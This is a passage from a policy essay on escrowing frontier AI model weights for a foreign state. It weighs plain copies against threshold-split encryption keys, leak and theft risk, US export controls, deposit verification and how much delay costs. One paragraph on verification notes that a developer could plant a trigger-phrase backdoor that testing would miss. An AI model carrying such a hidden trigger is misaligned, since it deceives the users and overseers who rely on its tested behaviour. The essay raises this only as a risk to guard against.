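Still, 2022 is one event, and Russia had just invaded a neighbour. A dispute between Brazil and the United States would be unlikely to unite the same governments. If the chance of a joint block were 0.1 instead of 0.3, five copies would give about a 90% chance that at least one stayed available. But all five could be blocked even if the governments holding them shared no grievance, because the United States claims re-export control over every copy, wherever it is, and could threaten five trustees almost as easily as one.

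Hosts can also fail together because of a dependency that nobody noticed. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June 2026 businesses using Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost access at once, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. Even a customer with contracts at three cloud companies depended on Anthropic alone for the models. An escrow would have the same weakness if every trustee had to wait for the developer to confirm the trigger, or if the five trustees were branches of the same bank.

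### Choosing the hosts

For a state worried about a Western coalition, keeping copies in Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan might be little safer than keeping one copy in any of them, since all four took part in the 2022 freeze. It would be safer to choose countries that have different allies and trading partners from one another.

*Reserves, Sanctions and Tariffs in a Time of Uncertainty* tests whether the currencies individual central banks chose to hold from 1999 to 2022 were related to sanctions, military alliances and disagreement in United Nations votes. The study is about owners of reserves, but a beneficiary choosing hosts could use the same measures to guess which ones would join the same freeze. Two possible hosts that share a defence treaty and nearly always vote alike should count as little more than one.

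In the example, replacing one of the five hosts with an outsider that never joins a joint block, but still blocks on its own with probability 0.4, raises the chance of at least one release from 70% to 88%. Even an outsider that blocks with probability 0.6 raises it to 82%, so a fairly unreliable host can be worth having if its reasons for refusing differ from everyone else's. Two copies, one with a coalition member and one with the first outsider, give 84%, which is better than five copies inside the coalition.

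The developer's state also has a say in where the copies go. Washington would probably be least willing to license a deposit in the countries least likely to follow it in a crisis. China would be the host most independent of the United States, and it's hard to imagine Washington allowing an American developer to put its best model there. A beneficiary might find it easier to use different developers, with an American model in one escrow and a European or Chinese model in another. This lowers the chance of losing everything, though the beneficiary may end up with the model it wanted less.

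### What extra copies cost

Moving the files is cheap and quick. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can send in about four and a half hours and a ten-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take a little over 12 hours on the slower connection. Real transfers are somewhat slower. A trustee could send each new version to five countries overnight, and a host that learns of a release at midday may be too late to stop it by evening.

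A thief benefits from the same speeds. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights defines five security levels, the fourth of which includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit per second, stealing two terabytes over the network would take about six months. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits could work without severely harming legitimate use. The concern about legitimate use has less force for an escrow, because nobody uses the copy before release, and the trustee can then hand over a disk.

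The main drawback of extra copies is a higher risk of theft or leakage. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each host has a 3% chance per year of losing control of its copy, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Over three years, the chance rises to 37%, compared with 9% for a single copy.

| Full copies | At least one release, hosts independent | At least one release, 0.3 chance of a joint block | At least one leak in a year |
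|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 3% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 6% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 14% |

If joint blocking is a real possibility, the third, fourth and fifth copies add leak risk and almost no access.

The hosts would not be equally secure, and the weakest one matters most. Four vaults with a 1% yearly risk and one with a 10% risk have a combined yearly risk of 13.5%, nearly the same as five at 3%. RAND notes that a thief can still get the weights from an additional, less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. It recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, starting at its second security level.

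In at least one clear case, an outside holder has leaked a model. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). The copy carried a watermark, which may help trace a leak but cannot undo it. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, which involved access to the model rather than a leak of its files. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access.

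An escrow vault should be safer than either of these. It has no customers, few people need to enter it, and it doesn't have to be connected to the internet. In 2024 RAND thought its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable states, was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that purpose-built sites at this level are now possible with proven technology, if their operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits would be inconvenient for a company serving the public but would matter little to a trustee that only stores files. So 3% may be too pessimistic for a good vault. But every host country would need its own vault, and the host's government can still enter with a court order and copy the weights, even if the vault keeps out foreign spies.

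If the weights leaked, the developer would lose control of its product, and their spread could harm others. The beneficiary would lose nothing and might even get the model early, so it has reason to ask for more copies than the developer will want to provide.

### Would a developer agree?

If developers refuse to deposit several unencrypted copies, which a holder could run immediately, these percentages will never apply to a real escrow.

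There is good evidence that AI companies would refuse to hand over copies of their weights. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI says it gives outsiders its most capable models through an online interface so that it keeps control of the weights. Governments would have their own doubts. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that agreements to transfer AI resources are limited mainly by whether the receiving state can show it won't use them against the sender. They expect this to remain the main limit even with better tools for checking compliance. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project between the United States and eight close allies, and even there each founding member would receive only part of the encrypted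 weights.

Others are more willing to share the weights. Belfield would let a licensed body in every member country hold them once security was good enough, and the new RAND designs make that condition easier to meet. After a leak, the developer would also still have know-how that the thief lacked. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that this know-how, unlike weights, is spread across code, documents and people's heads. The thief would have one model but not the ability to make the next, though RAND's earlier study warns that the model's design might be inferred from its weights. Losing even one model would be a large loss, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost one to three billion dollars.

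The objection mostly holds for the newest closed models. It is weaker for a model that its developer has already replaced, and for a developer that badly wants the contract. It also concerns a different problem from a freeze. A state that asks for five copies and gets none finds out before it has paid or given anything up, so it can still build its own system or buy from someone else, whereas Russia's money was already abroad when it was frozen.

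A developer would agree to two copies more readily than five. In the example, the second copy raises the developer's yearly leak risk from 3% to 6%, and it raises the beneficiary's chance of release from 60% to 84% if the second host is independent of the first. The parties would probably argue more about which country should host the second copy than about whether to have one.

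## If encrypted copies are delivered in advance, what is left to block?

A developer that refuses to leave runnable copies of its model in five countries may still agree to leave an encrypted copy with the beneficiary. Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a very short key. If Brazil already has the scrambled weights when the crisis comes, a government that wants to block its access to the model has to keep Brazil from getting the key. That is harder than stopping a vault from handing over a file, because the developer can split the key among holders in several countries. The government can still succeed if enough holders give in, and the United States can also act through the chips Brazil needs to run the model.

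### From a large file to a short key

Encrypted pre-delivery would work like this:

1. The developer generates a random key and uses it to encrypt the weights, along with the software needed to run them.
2. It sends the encrypted file to Brazil, which can make as many copies as it likes.
3. It splits the key among holders in different countries.
4. The contract defines the release trigger and names whoever decides that it has occurred.
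5. After the trigger, the holders send their parts to Brazil, which rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the model onto its chips.

The slow step, transferring the encrypted files, is finished before any dispute begins, so only the key remains to be sent. A standard strong key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, while the files of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, about sixty billion times as much. An ambassador could read the key over the telephone as 64 letters and digits. Brazil could then decrypt the files in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

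Reserves have no equivalent to pre-delivery, because an institution inside the euro system always has to complete a euro payment. With an encrypted copy delivered in advance, Brazil can complete the transfer alone once it has the key.

A government can still intervene while the trigger is being confirmed. The holders could shorten that time by releasing the key automatically, for example after monitoring computers in Brazil had failed to reach the model for thirty days. But a key released by mistake can't be taken back, whereas a bank can at least ask for the return of a mistaken payment. Developers will therefore probably insist that a person confirm the trigger, so some delay will remain.

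### How to split a key

If one trustee holds the whole key, its host state can order the trustee to withhold it, or seize it and decrypt the weights. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to make a threshold key, which is split among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it but fewer than k cannot.

When two holders are enough, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, so the key is the height of the line at x = 0. The five holders receive the heights at x = 1 to x = 5, which are 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the key. For example, holders 2 and 5 calculate the slope as (27 − 15) / (5 − 2) = 4, then subtract two steps of 4 from 15 to get 7.

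Holder 2 alone knows one point, and many lines pass through it. In this simple version, the holder can still tell that the key is odd, because 15 minus twice a whole number is always odd. Real systems prevent this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. With 11 as the prime, the shares become 0, 4, 8, 1 and 5. Holder 2's share is then consistent with every key from 0 to 10, each with exactly one slope, so it reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

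A raid on one holder would therefore yield a useless number. Chavez similarly argues that if a cloud provider has neither the key nor the readable data, an order to produce the data yields only scrambled files.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes a related way to keep signed records secret until agreed rules allow their disclosure. Its trustees create the key together, so no central operator ever holds all of it, and an independent auditor settles disputes about which records count. An escrow could use both features. With a jointly created key, the developer could encrypt each new version for the same trustees without visiting five countries again. A separate arbitrator would also make it harder for a holder to justify a refusal by claiming doubts about the trigger.

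### How many holders should it take?

With the invented figures from the previous section, each of five holders independently honours the trigger with probability 0.6 and leaks its share in a given year with probability 0.03. Suppose two shares are enough for release. The chance that nobody honours the trigger is 0.4⁵, or 1%, and the chance that exactly one holder does is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 7.7%. That leaves a 91% chance of release. The same calculation gives a 0.85% chance that at least two shares leak in a given year.

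The table's fourth column uses the other assumption from the previous section, a 0.3 chance that all five holders refuse together. Each holder's overall chance of honouring the trigger is still 0.6.

| Shares needed | Refusals needed to block | Release, holders independent | Release, 0.3 chance of a joint block | Key leaks in a year (leaks independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 99% | 70% | 14% |
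| 2 of 5 | 4 | 91% | 70% | 0.85% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 68% | 68% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 34% | 59% | 0.0004% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 8% | 32% | almost 0 |

The top row matches the result for five plain copies. If the holders decide independently, requiring a second share lowers Brazil's chance of access by eight percentage points and cuts the leak risk to about a seventeenth. Requiring a third share lowers the chance of access by another 23 points. Brazil would want a threshold of two, and a developer worried about leaks would want three. Either threshold is better for both of them than a single plain copy, which in the same example gives a 60% chance of release and a 3% yearly risk of a leak.

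Joint blocking removes most of this disagreement. As with plain copies, the chance of release cannot exceed 70%. When there is no common refusal, each holder honours the trigger six times out of seven, so three willing holders are nearly always available. Requiring three shares instead of two then lowers Brazil's chance of release by less than two percentage points. If the parties mainly fear a common refusal, they should settle on three shares and concentrate on finding holders that will not all refuse together.

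Splitting a key cannot by itself provide that kind of independence. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about a Chinese escrow system that would store the identities behind AI agents and reveal them only through due process. It accepts that splitting the key would protect best against abuse, but notes that the state would in practice still appoint the holders, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". Similarly, the holders of a weight key could be spread across five countries and all still depend on the same American bank.

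Several shares can also leak together. If all five holders used the same storage device, and it had a 0.5% chance of being broken into each year, the total yearly risk could not fall below 0.5% at any threshold. With three shares needed, a leak through this common flaw would be nearly twenty times as likely as the independent leaks in the table. The holders should therefore use different equipment as well as answer to different governments.

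The leak column also doesn't show who would get the key. An outside thief would need the encrypted file too, but Brazil already has it, so Brazil has the most to gain from bribing holders before any trigger. The developer could raise the threshold, or it could openly give Brazil one of the five shares and require three. Brazil would then need two of the other four, which gives an 82% chance of release if the holders decide independently, and about a 0.5% chance each year that Brazil obtains enough leaked shares. An outsider would need to steal three shares.

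### What US export rules do with the file and the key

American export rules treat the encrypted file much more leniently than its key. Under section 734.18 of BIS's regulations, as of August 2026, sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if the material is unclassified and protected by end-to-end encryption that meets the US federal standard or is at least as effective. Nobody may intentionally store the file in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China but not Brazil or Singapore. Having access to the encrypted file does not count as a release either.

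The exemption might therefore let an American developer send Brazil the encrypted weights without a licence. It applies only to "technology" and "software", and lawyers dispute how well weights fit those words. In its AI diffusion rule, BIS (2025) listed weights among the "eligible software and technology" for a licence exception, which suggests it thought they fit. A government lawyer who argued that weights were neither technology nor software would also weaken the case for controlling them at all.

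According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally rescinded that rule with effect from 19 November 2026, six months after the GAO had found it still in force. The rescission removed entry 4E091, the control on weights, and the related provision for weights produced abroad. Developers therefore no longer face a licence requirement written specifically for weights. But the government can still impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it did in June.

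The definition of end-to-end encryption is a harder problem for an escrow, because it forbids giving the means of decryption to a third party. Brazil's key holders are third parties. If one share is enough to open the file, each of them has the means of decryption and the exemption clearly does not apply. If two or three shares are needed, no single holder has the means, but a group of them does. The regulation does not mention split keys, and BIS could read it either way. A developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption without asking BIS first.

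Even if the file qualifies, section 734.19 requires a licence to transfer the information that opens it whenever transferring the contents would need one, if the sender knows that an unauthorised release will follow. A holder that sends Brazil its share of the key after the trigger would know this. There might be no licence requirement in ordinary times, but Washington could create one on the first day of the crisis, when Brazil has the file but not yet the key.

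Another part of section 734.19 covers this timing for software licence keys, which let a customer use or renew software. If the government imposes a licence requirement after the software has been delivered, later keys need a licence even though the original delivery did not. A decryption key for weights may not count as a software key under this rule, but the rule shows that BIS doesn't regard a lawful first delivery as settling what happens later. Under the same rule, a licence for the original software also covers its key. By analogy, this gives Brazil another reason to insist on one licence for the whole arrangement.

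Choosing a Canadian developer would not obviously help. A Canadian government notice, carried by the customs brokers' society CSCB, also allows companies to store encrypted technology on foreign servers, but only if they manage the key so that there is no more than a remote possibility of anyone outside Canada examining the contents. An escrow is meant to let a foreign government use the contents one day, so it would have trouble meeting that condition.

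### Does the file contain the promised model?

Unlike a central bank with euro reserves, Brazil would have to test whether the weights it received were real, because well-encrypted data looks like random noise. A dishonest developer could send two terabytes of noise, and Brazil would discover the fraud only after the holders had released the key.

A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, helps with part of the problem. In practice, nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. Before encryption, the developer and inspectors chosen by both sides could meet in a room with computers that have no outside connection. They would record the hash of the weights, test the model, encrypt the same files, and record the hash of the encrypted version. Brazil would then calculate the hash of the file it receives. If it matches the second recorded hash, Brazil has the file that was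 encrypted in the room.

The hash shows only that two files are identical, so the test run has to establish that the model performs well. The inspectors could give it tasks that the developer had not seen in advance. They could also send the same questions to the deposited model and the developer's public service, with random variation switched off in both, and check that the answers nearly match. Small differences are normal because different chips round numbers differently. The inspectors should build the running system from the deposit alone, or they may not notice that a part is missing, such as the software that converts text into the numbers the model works with.

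They also need to check the key, because one of its shares could be wrong even if the file is perfect. Before the shares leave the room, the inspectors can rebuild the key from several combinations of them and confirm that it opens the encrypted file. Some forms of secret sharing also let each holder check its own share against published values without revealing the share.

These checks don't rule out a hidden fault. A developer can train a model to behave normally except when it receives a particular phrase, and a few days of testing would probably not find the phrase. A developer that wants more customers has little reason to do this, but its government might ask it to. Brazil could reduce the risk by demanding the same weights that the developer uses to serve its own customers, since a sabotaged model would then endanger them too.

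Each new version the developer deposits requires repeating the whole procedure. This makes frequent updates expensive, so a beneficiary may settle for a hash and a shorter test for minor ones.

### Lost keys and files that cannot be recalled

Splitting a key protects against accidents as well as refusals. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost during the contract, a key that needs three of five shares has about a 0.1% chance of becoming unusable, because at least three shares must be lost. The risk would be 5% for an unsplit key and 23% for a key that needs all five shares. Even so, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* lists key recovery, and getting enough holders to act when needed, among the drawbacks of a nationwide threshold system.

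A holder that has decided to refuse can also claim that it lost its share, and Brazil could not easily prove otherwise. Regular drills would help, with each holder proving mathematically that it still has its share without revealing it. A loss reported soon after a successful drill would look suspicious. This might deter a private trustee worried about its reputation, but it would do little against a host state that openly forbids the release and blocks claims for damages, as the EU did for Russia's reserves.

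The developer's main worry is that it cannot get the encrypted file back. A custodian can keep frozen assets until a dispute is over, but Brazil may have made a hundred copies of the file. If somebody steals enough key shares five years later, or finds a flaw in the encryption, every copy becomes readable. The standard ciphers have held up well, so theft of carelessly guarded shares is more likely. A developer that delivers the file in advance therefore relies on the shares being kept safe for as long as the model is worth stealing.

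Holders can limit the accumulated risk by periodically generating new shares of the same key and destroying the old ones. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones. If three of five shares are needed to rebuild the key and each holder has a 3% chance per year of leaking a share, the chance that a thief obtains the key over three years is about 0.6% without replacement. Replacing the shares every year lowers it to about 0.08%, because a thief then has to collect three shares within the same year.

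The parties can also end the escrow without retrieving the file. If three shares are needed to rebuild the key and three holders destroy theirs, the remaining two are useless and Brazil is left with a file it can never decrypt. The developer then has to trust that those three holders kept no copies and that nobody had already rebuilt the key. It would have a similar problem with unencrypted copies, but then a single dishonest holder could keep the model available.

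### Encryption that opens by itself

Time-lock encryption needs no key holders. The sender locks the file with a puzzle that can only be solved by a long calculation, such as squaring a number trillions of times and keeping the remainder after each step. Every step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The sender knows a mathematical shortcut and can create the puzzle quickly. Once Brazil has the file, no foreign government can stop it from running the calculation.

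The opening date is hard to control. In 1999 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of such puzzles, set one that he expected to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computation, and a team with purpose-built hardware needed about two months. A developer that wanted a lock to last two years could not be sure how soon a determined state would open it.

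A more basic limitation is that a calculation cannot detect whether Brazil has been cut off. The lock would open on schedule even if the developer had served Brazil perfectly, and it would stay closed in the first week of an actual cut-off. The developer would therefore have to be willing to give Brazil the model eventually, which makes the arrangement more like a delayed sale than an insurance policy.

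A time lock could still be useful as a backstop. The holders would release the key early if the trigger occurred, and the time lock would open the file later if they all refused. In the example with a 0.3 chance of a joint block, Brazil would still get the model if the block happened, but late, when it might be worth much less. A later president could not withhold a time-locked file that had already been delivered, just as a later president could not use the GPS satellites built without the ability to degrade their signal to do so.

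Brazil would receive the file and a slow means of opening it. BIS would probably treat this as an export of the contents, regardless of the encryption. Washington would therefore have to agree at the start, and a state already on bad terms with the United States would be unlikely to get the licence.

### Weights that run only on protected chips

Giving Brazil the key is the last step the holders control. After that, Brazil can copy the weights or pass them to anyone. Developers could try to prevent this by sending weights that decrypt only inside protected chips, so that Brazil could use the model without seeing the weights. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is an early commercial standard of this kind.

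In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a more ambitious version, in which a small security processor added to each AI chip would enforce agreed rules and prove to outsiders that the chip had followed them. A state could then share a model with another state's chips without being able to withdraw it later. The recipient could use the model privately but not extract its weights or remove its safeguards. This is close to what an escrow is for, and it would also address much of the danger of spreading the weights.

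The technology does not remove the need for a trustee. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which a developer's chips would not run a new model until the developer had shared it with named states. They think this rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider. They think it more likely that states would share models because an agreement required it, and that ordinary political pressure would enforce the agreement.

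They are also cautious about existing hardware. Manufacturers design commercial security features for lower stakes than a contest between states and are under pressure to release new chips quickly. Buyers cannot easily judge the result, and physical protection is harder to verify than software. A model's owner has little margin for error, since an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract the weights. Chavez likewise writes that confidential computing, the existing technology for protecting data while a chip processes it, is not yet a complete answer.

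For Brazil the bigger concern is whoever controls the chip. A chip can require an operating licence that its maker or another authority has to renew periodically. If the licence lapses, the model stops running. Washington could then block the model by giving an order to one American chip company, without having to persuade three key holders in three countries.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two defences against abuse by one side. The chips could be designed to accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had signed them. Rival blocs could also each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock itself if the two disagreed. The signatures would stop Washington from changing the terms alone, provided that the original terms did not require renewals. Paired processors would protect Brazil from a hidden back door, but they would also allow either bloc's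 processor to stop the chip. In a crisis, Brazil would be better served by a chip that kept working when the blocs disagreed, while the developer would want one that locked.

Brazil must first obtain the chips, which the November 2026 rule has made harder. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send certain advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Washington can therefore refuse Brazil the hardware long before any trigger, for reasons unrelated to the escrow.

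The rule also applies to some chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts using covered chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Brazil could run an escrowed model for its own ministries without needing authorisation under this provision. But the United States now claims a say over how the owners of installed chips use them, and a later rule could extend that claim to other uses.

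The licence requirement for Brazil has an exception for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one could. That may work well for everyday computing, but an escrow would again depend on rented chips, which US authorities can order switched off.

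## How much does delay cost the state that is waiting?

A government that does not want to refuse a release outright can delay it with a licence review, a court case or a dispute over the trigger. Delay harms the beneficiary of an escrow more than the owner of frozen money, because a bank balance keeps most of its value while a model falls behind newer ones.

If a central bank has €100 billion frozen for 18 days, earning nothing while prices rise at an assumed 4% a year, the money loses about 0.2% of its purchasing power. The freeze of Russia's reserves had lasted 56 months by the end of October 2026. At the same inflation rate, a balance that earns nothing for that long loses about a sixth of its purchasing power. The nominal principal is still there, and interest could make up much of the loss, though the owner may never receive it.

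The bigger cost of delay is usually the loss of liquidity. A central bank that runs out of dollars in the second week of a currency crisis gains little from recovering all its reserves in the tenth week. But if it can borrow enough to get through the crisis, the reserves are nearly as useful after the crisis as they were before it.

A deposited model also keeps its capabilities, but its value falls because developers keep releasing better models, some of them free.

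### How quickly newer models overtake it

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In data up to 1 September 2026, the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. OpenAI's o3 led the index with 147 points in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro led it with 162 a year later. A state that received o3 after a one-year block would have had a weaker model than Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download by then.

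The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. An 18-day block would take up more than a third of that time. But losing first place may do the beneficiary little harm. When Anthropic's Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, it led by less than one point, well within the margin of error.

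The lead over free models matters more, because that lead is what an escrow has to offer. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, or 8 points on the index. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since the open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. When they required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by 14 points a year gives about seven months.

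These figures give the age of the closed model that today's best free model can match. A beneficiary needs to know how long a newly deposited model will stay ahead of free models, and that period has usually been longer than the ages given here. The table uses Epoch's September scores for some of the models that led the index.

| Leading model | Released | Score | First open-weight models to score higher | Length of lead |
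|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 6 months |

The two measures differ because one strong open-weight model can overtake several former leaders at once, and the oldest of those leaders has been ahead for much longer than the newest. The scores have margins of error of two or three points, so each lead could be some months shorter or longer.

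There are also reasons to think that the index understates the gap. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. On the other hand, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on a different index, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

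Cybersecurity is where a state is most likely to want the best model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that these figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3's failure on the V8 vulnerabilities in July suggests that AISI was right to be cautious.

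Four months is therefore a fairly pessimistic estimate of the lead, and eight months is plausible.

### What a block costs

Suppose the deposit's whole value is its lead over free models, and that the lead lasts four months, or 122 days. An 18-day block, the length of the American licence requirement of June 2026, would use up about 15% of that lead. A block as long as the freeze on Russia's reserves would last fourteen times as long as the lead. If the lead were eight months, the shorter block would use up 7% of it, and the longer one would last seven times as long as the lead.

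The 15% figure probably understates the loss, because it weights every day of the lead equally, while the model is furthest ahead at the start. If the model's advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over T days, the benefit of having it for the whole period is the area of a triangle. A state that receives it after d days gets only the smaller triangle that remains, which is (1 − d/T)² of the total. With d = 18 and T = 122, that is about 73%, so a state that waits 18 days loses about 27% of the benefit.

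The escrow's own procedures also cause delay. In the Brazilian example, the trigger requires thirty days without access, and the arbitrator may take another two weeks to confirm it. If so, 44 days, or 36% of a four-month lead, pass before anyone tries to block anything. An 18-day block brings the total to 62 days and leaves Brazil with about 24% of the original benefit. With an eight-month lead, Brazil would keep about 55%.

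This still assumes that the cut-off begins on the day the developer releases the model. If the deposit is already two months old at the cut-off, the trigger and the arbitrator use up all but 17 days of the remaining two months, and an 18-day block then outlasts the lead.

Actual progress is less regular. When Fable came out on 9 June, it was 11.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, then the leading open-weight model, on Epoch's index. GLM-5.2 appeared a week later, while the licence requirement was in force. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. But on Epoch's index it scored nearly six points below Opus 4.8 and only one point above Kimi K2.6. Fable therefore lost about 9% of its lead during the block, a change small enough to be measurement error.

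A longer block would have hurt the waiting state much more. In July, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which scored only 5 points below Fable, and said it would publish the weights at the end of the month. A state that had waited seven weeks for Fable would have lost more than half of its advantage, most of it in a single release.

A host can therefore defeat the guarantee by delay alone. It could tell Brazil that it intended to honour the contract once its courts or export officials had finished their review. This would probably do less harm to the host's diplomatic relations than an open refusal, and Brazil would find it harder to show that the host was acting in bad faith. A central bank whose reserves were delayed in this way would at least have the money at the end.

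A deadline in the contract would not help much, because the host can override the contract. Having several hosts helps more. With plain copies in five countries, Brazil waits only for the quickest host. With a split key that needs three of five shares, it waits for the third quickest holder, so two slow holders cause no delay, but three can.

### Deposits that stop coming

A central bank that deposits €100 billion with a custodian still has €100 billion there if it never adds another euro, but the beneficiary of an escrow needs a new deposit each time the developer releases a better model. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. These releases were 51 days apart on average, a rate of about seven a year.

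Each deposit gives the developer's state another chance to intervene. If Washington had to license each one, and each had a 95% chance of approval independently of the others, the chance that it would approve all seven in a year would be about 70%. A single licence covering future models would remove the separate decisions, but as Chavez noted, the government can revoke a licence without notice.

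Washington can end the guarantee without acting against the trustee, the host or the copy already in escrow. If it tells the developer to deposit no more models, the guarantee expires as the last one becomes outdated. In this respect escrow is weaker than a reserve, whose value does not depend on further deposits.

The developer could also weaken the guarantee without clearly breaking the contract. It might offer a weaker version under the same model name, or keep its best system for internal use. Edwards and Emberson point out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. A duty to deposit every model on general sale would have covered Fable but not Mythos, which only selected partners could use. In *Import Imperatives*, a guide to how middle powers should import AI, Leicht expects similar trouble with ordinary suppliers, which may raise prices or stop offering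 the full-powered version.

A contract could require the trustee to release a developer's previous model if the developer brought out a new one and did not deposit it within thirty days. Washington could then no longer let the guarantee expire without a response. After a missed deposit, Brazil would also have months of warning before its users lost access, whereas Russia's custodians gave it no such warning. But developers would resist the clause because a late inspection or a delayed licence would trigger the release of a valuable model. The hosts could also still block the release.

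Brazil would have a better chance of getting new deposits if it had something to withhold in return. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that followed a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, mentions Brazil's energy resources as something the United States wants. Brazil could make electricity for American data centres conditional on continued deposits. But the memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers go elsewhere.

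### What an old model is still good for

The calculation so far covers only the lead. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters does not need the best model, and its letters do not get worse when a competitor releases a new one. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, since the provider cannot change or withdraw a model whose weights the user holds. A released deposit would offer the same benefit.

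The Stanford memo distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that require frontier models, and finds that many governments have not yet worked out which of their uses belong in each group. How quickly an escrowed model loses its value depends largely on that mix. A two-year-old deposit might keep nearly all of its value if most of Brazil's demand is for hospitals and offices, but it could be worth little after six months if Brazil mainly wants to find software flaws before attackers do.

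However, an open-weight model can also draft discharge letters. For ordinary tasks, then, the escrow saves only the work of switching models. That work can be substantial, because a hospital may have tested its software with one model and would have to test it again with another. Suppose retesting takes six months. A deposit released in the first week would save almost all of that work, but one released in the seventh month would save none, because the hospital would already have switched.

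Delay still matters to a state that wants escrowed weights to keep services running, because it can accept an old model but not a long interruption. A state that cares mainly about its hospitals would be better off testing an open-weight model in advance and keeping it ready to run.

Leicht thinks the "good enough" category may be smaller than governments expect. Firms with weaker AI could lose to rivals with better systems, much as tiny differences in speed decide who profits in high-frequency trading. Government offices could face a flood of AI-written applications and lawsuits that older models could not handle. Attackers would have near-frontier systems. He presents these as possibilities, and the argument is most convincing for security, where defenders need to keep up with attackers. It is less convincing for discharge letters, because a hospital does not lose patients to a foreign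 hospital that writes the letters slightly faster.

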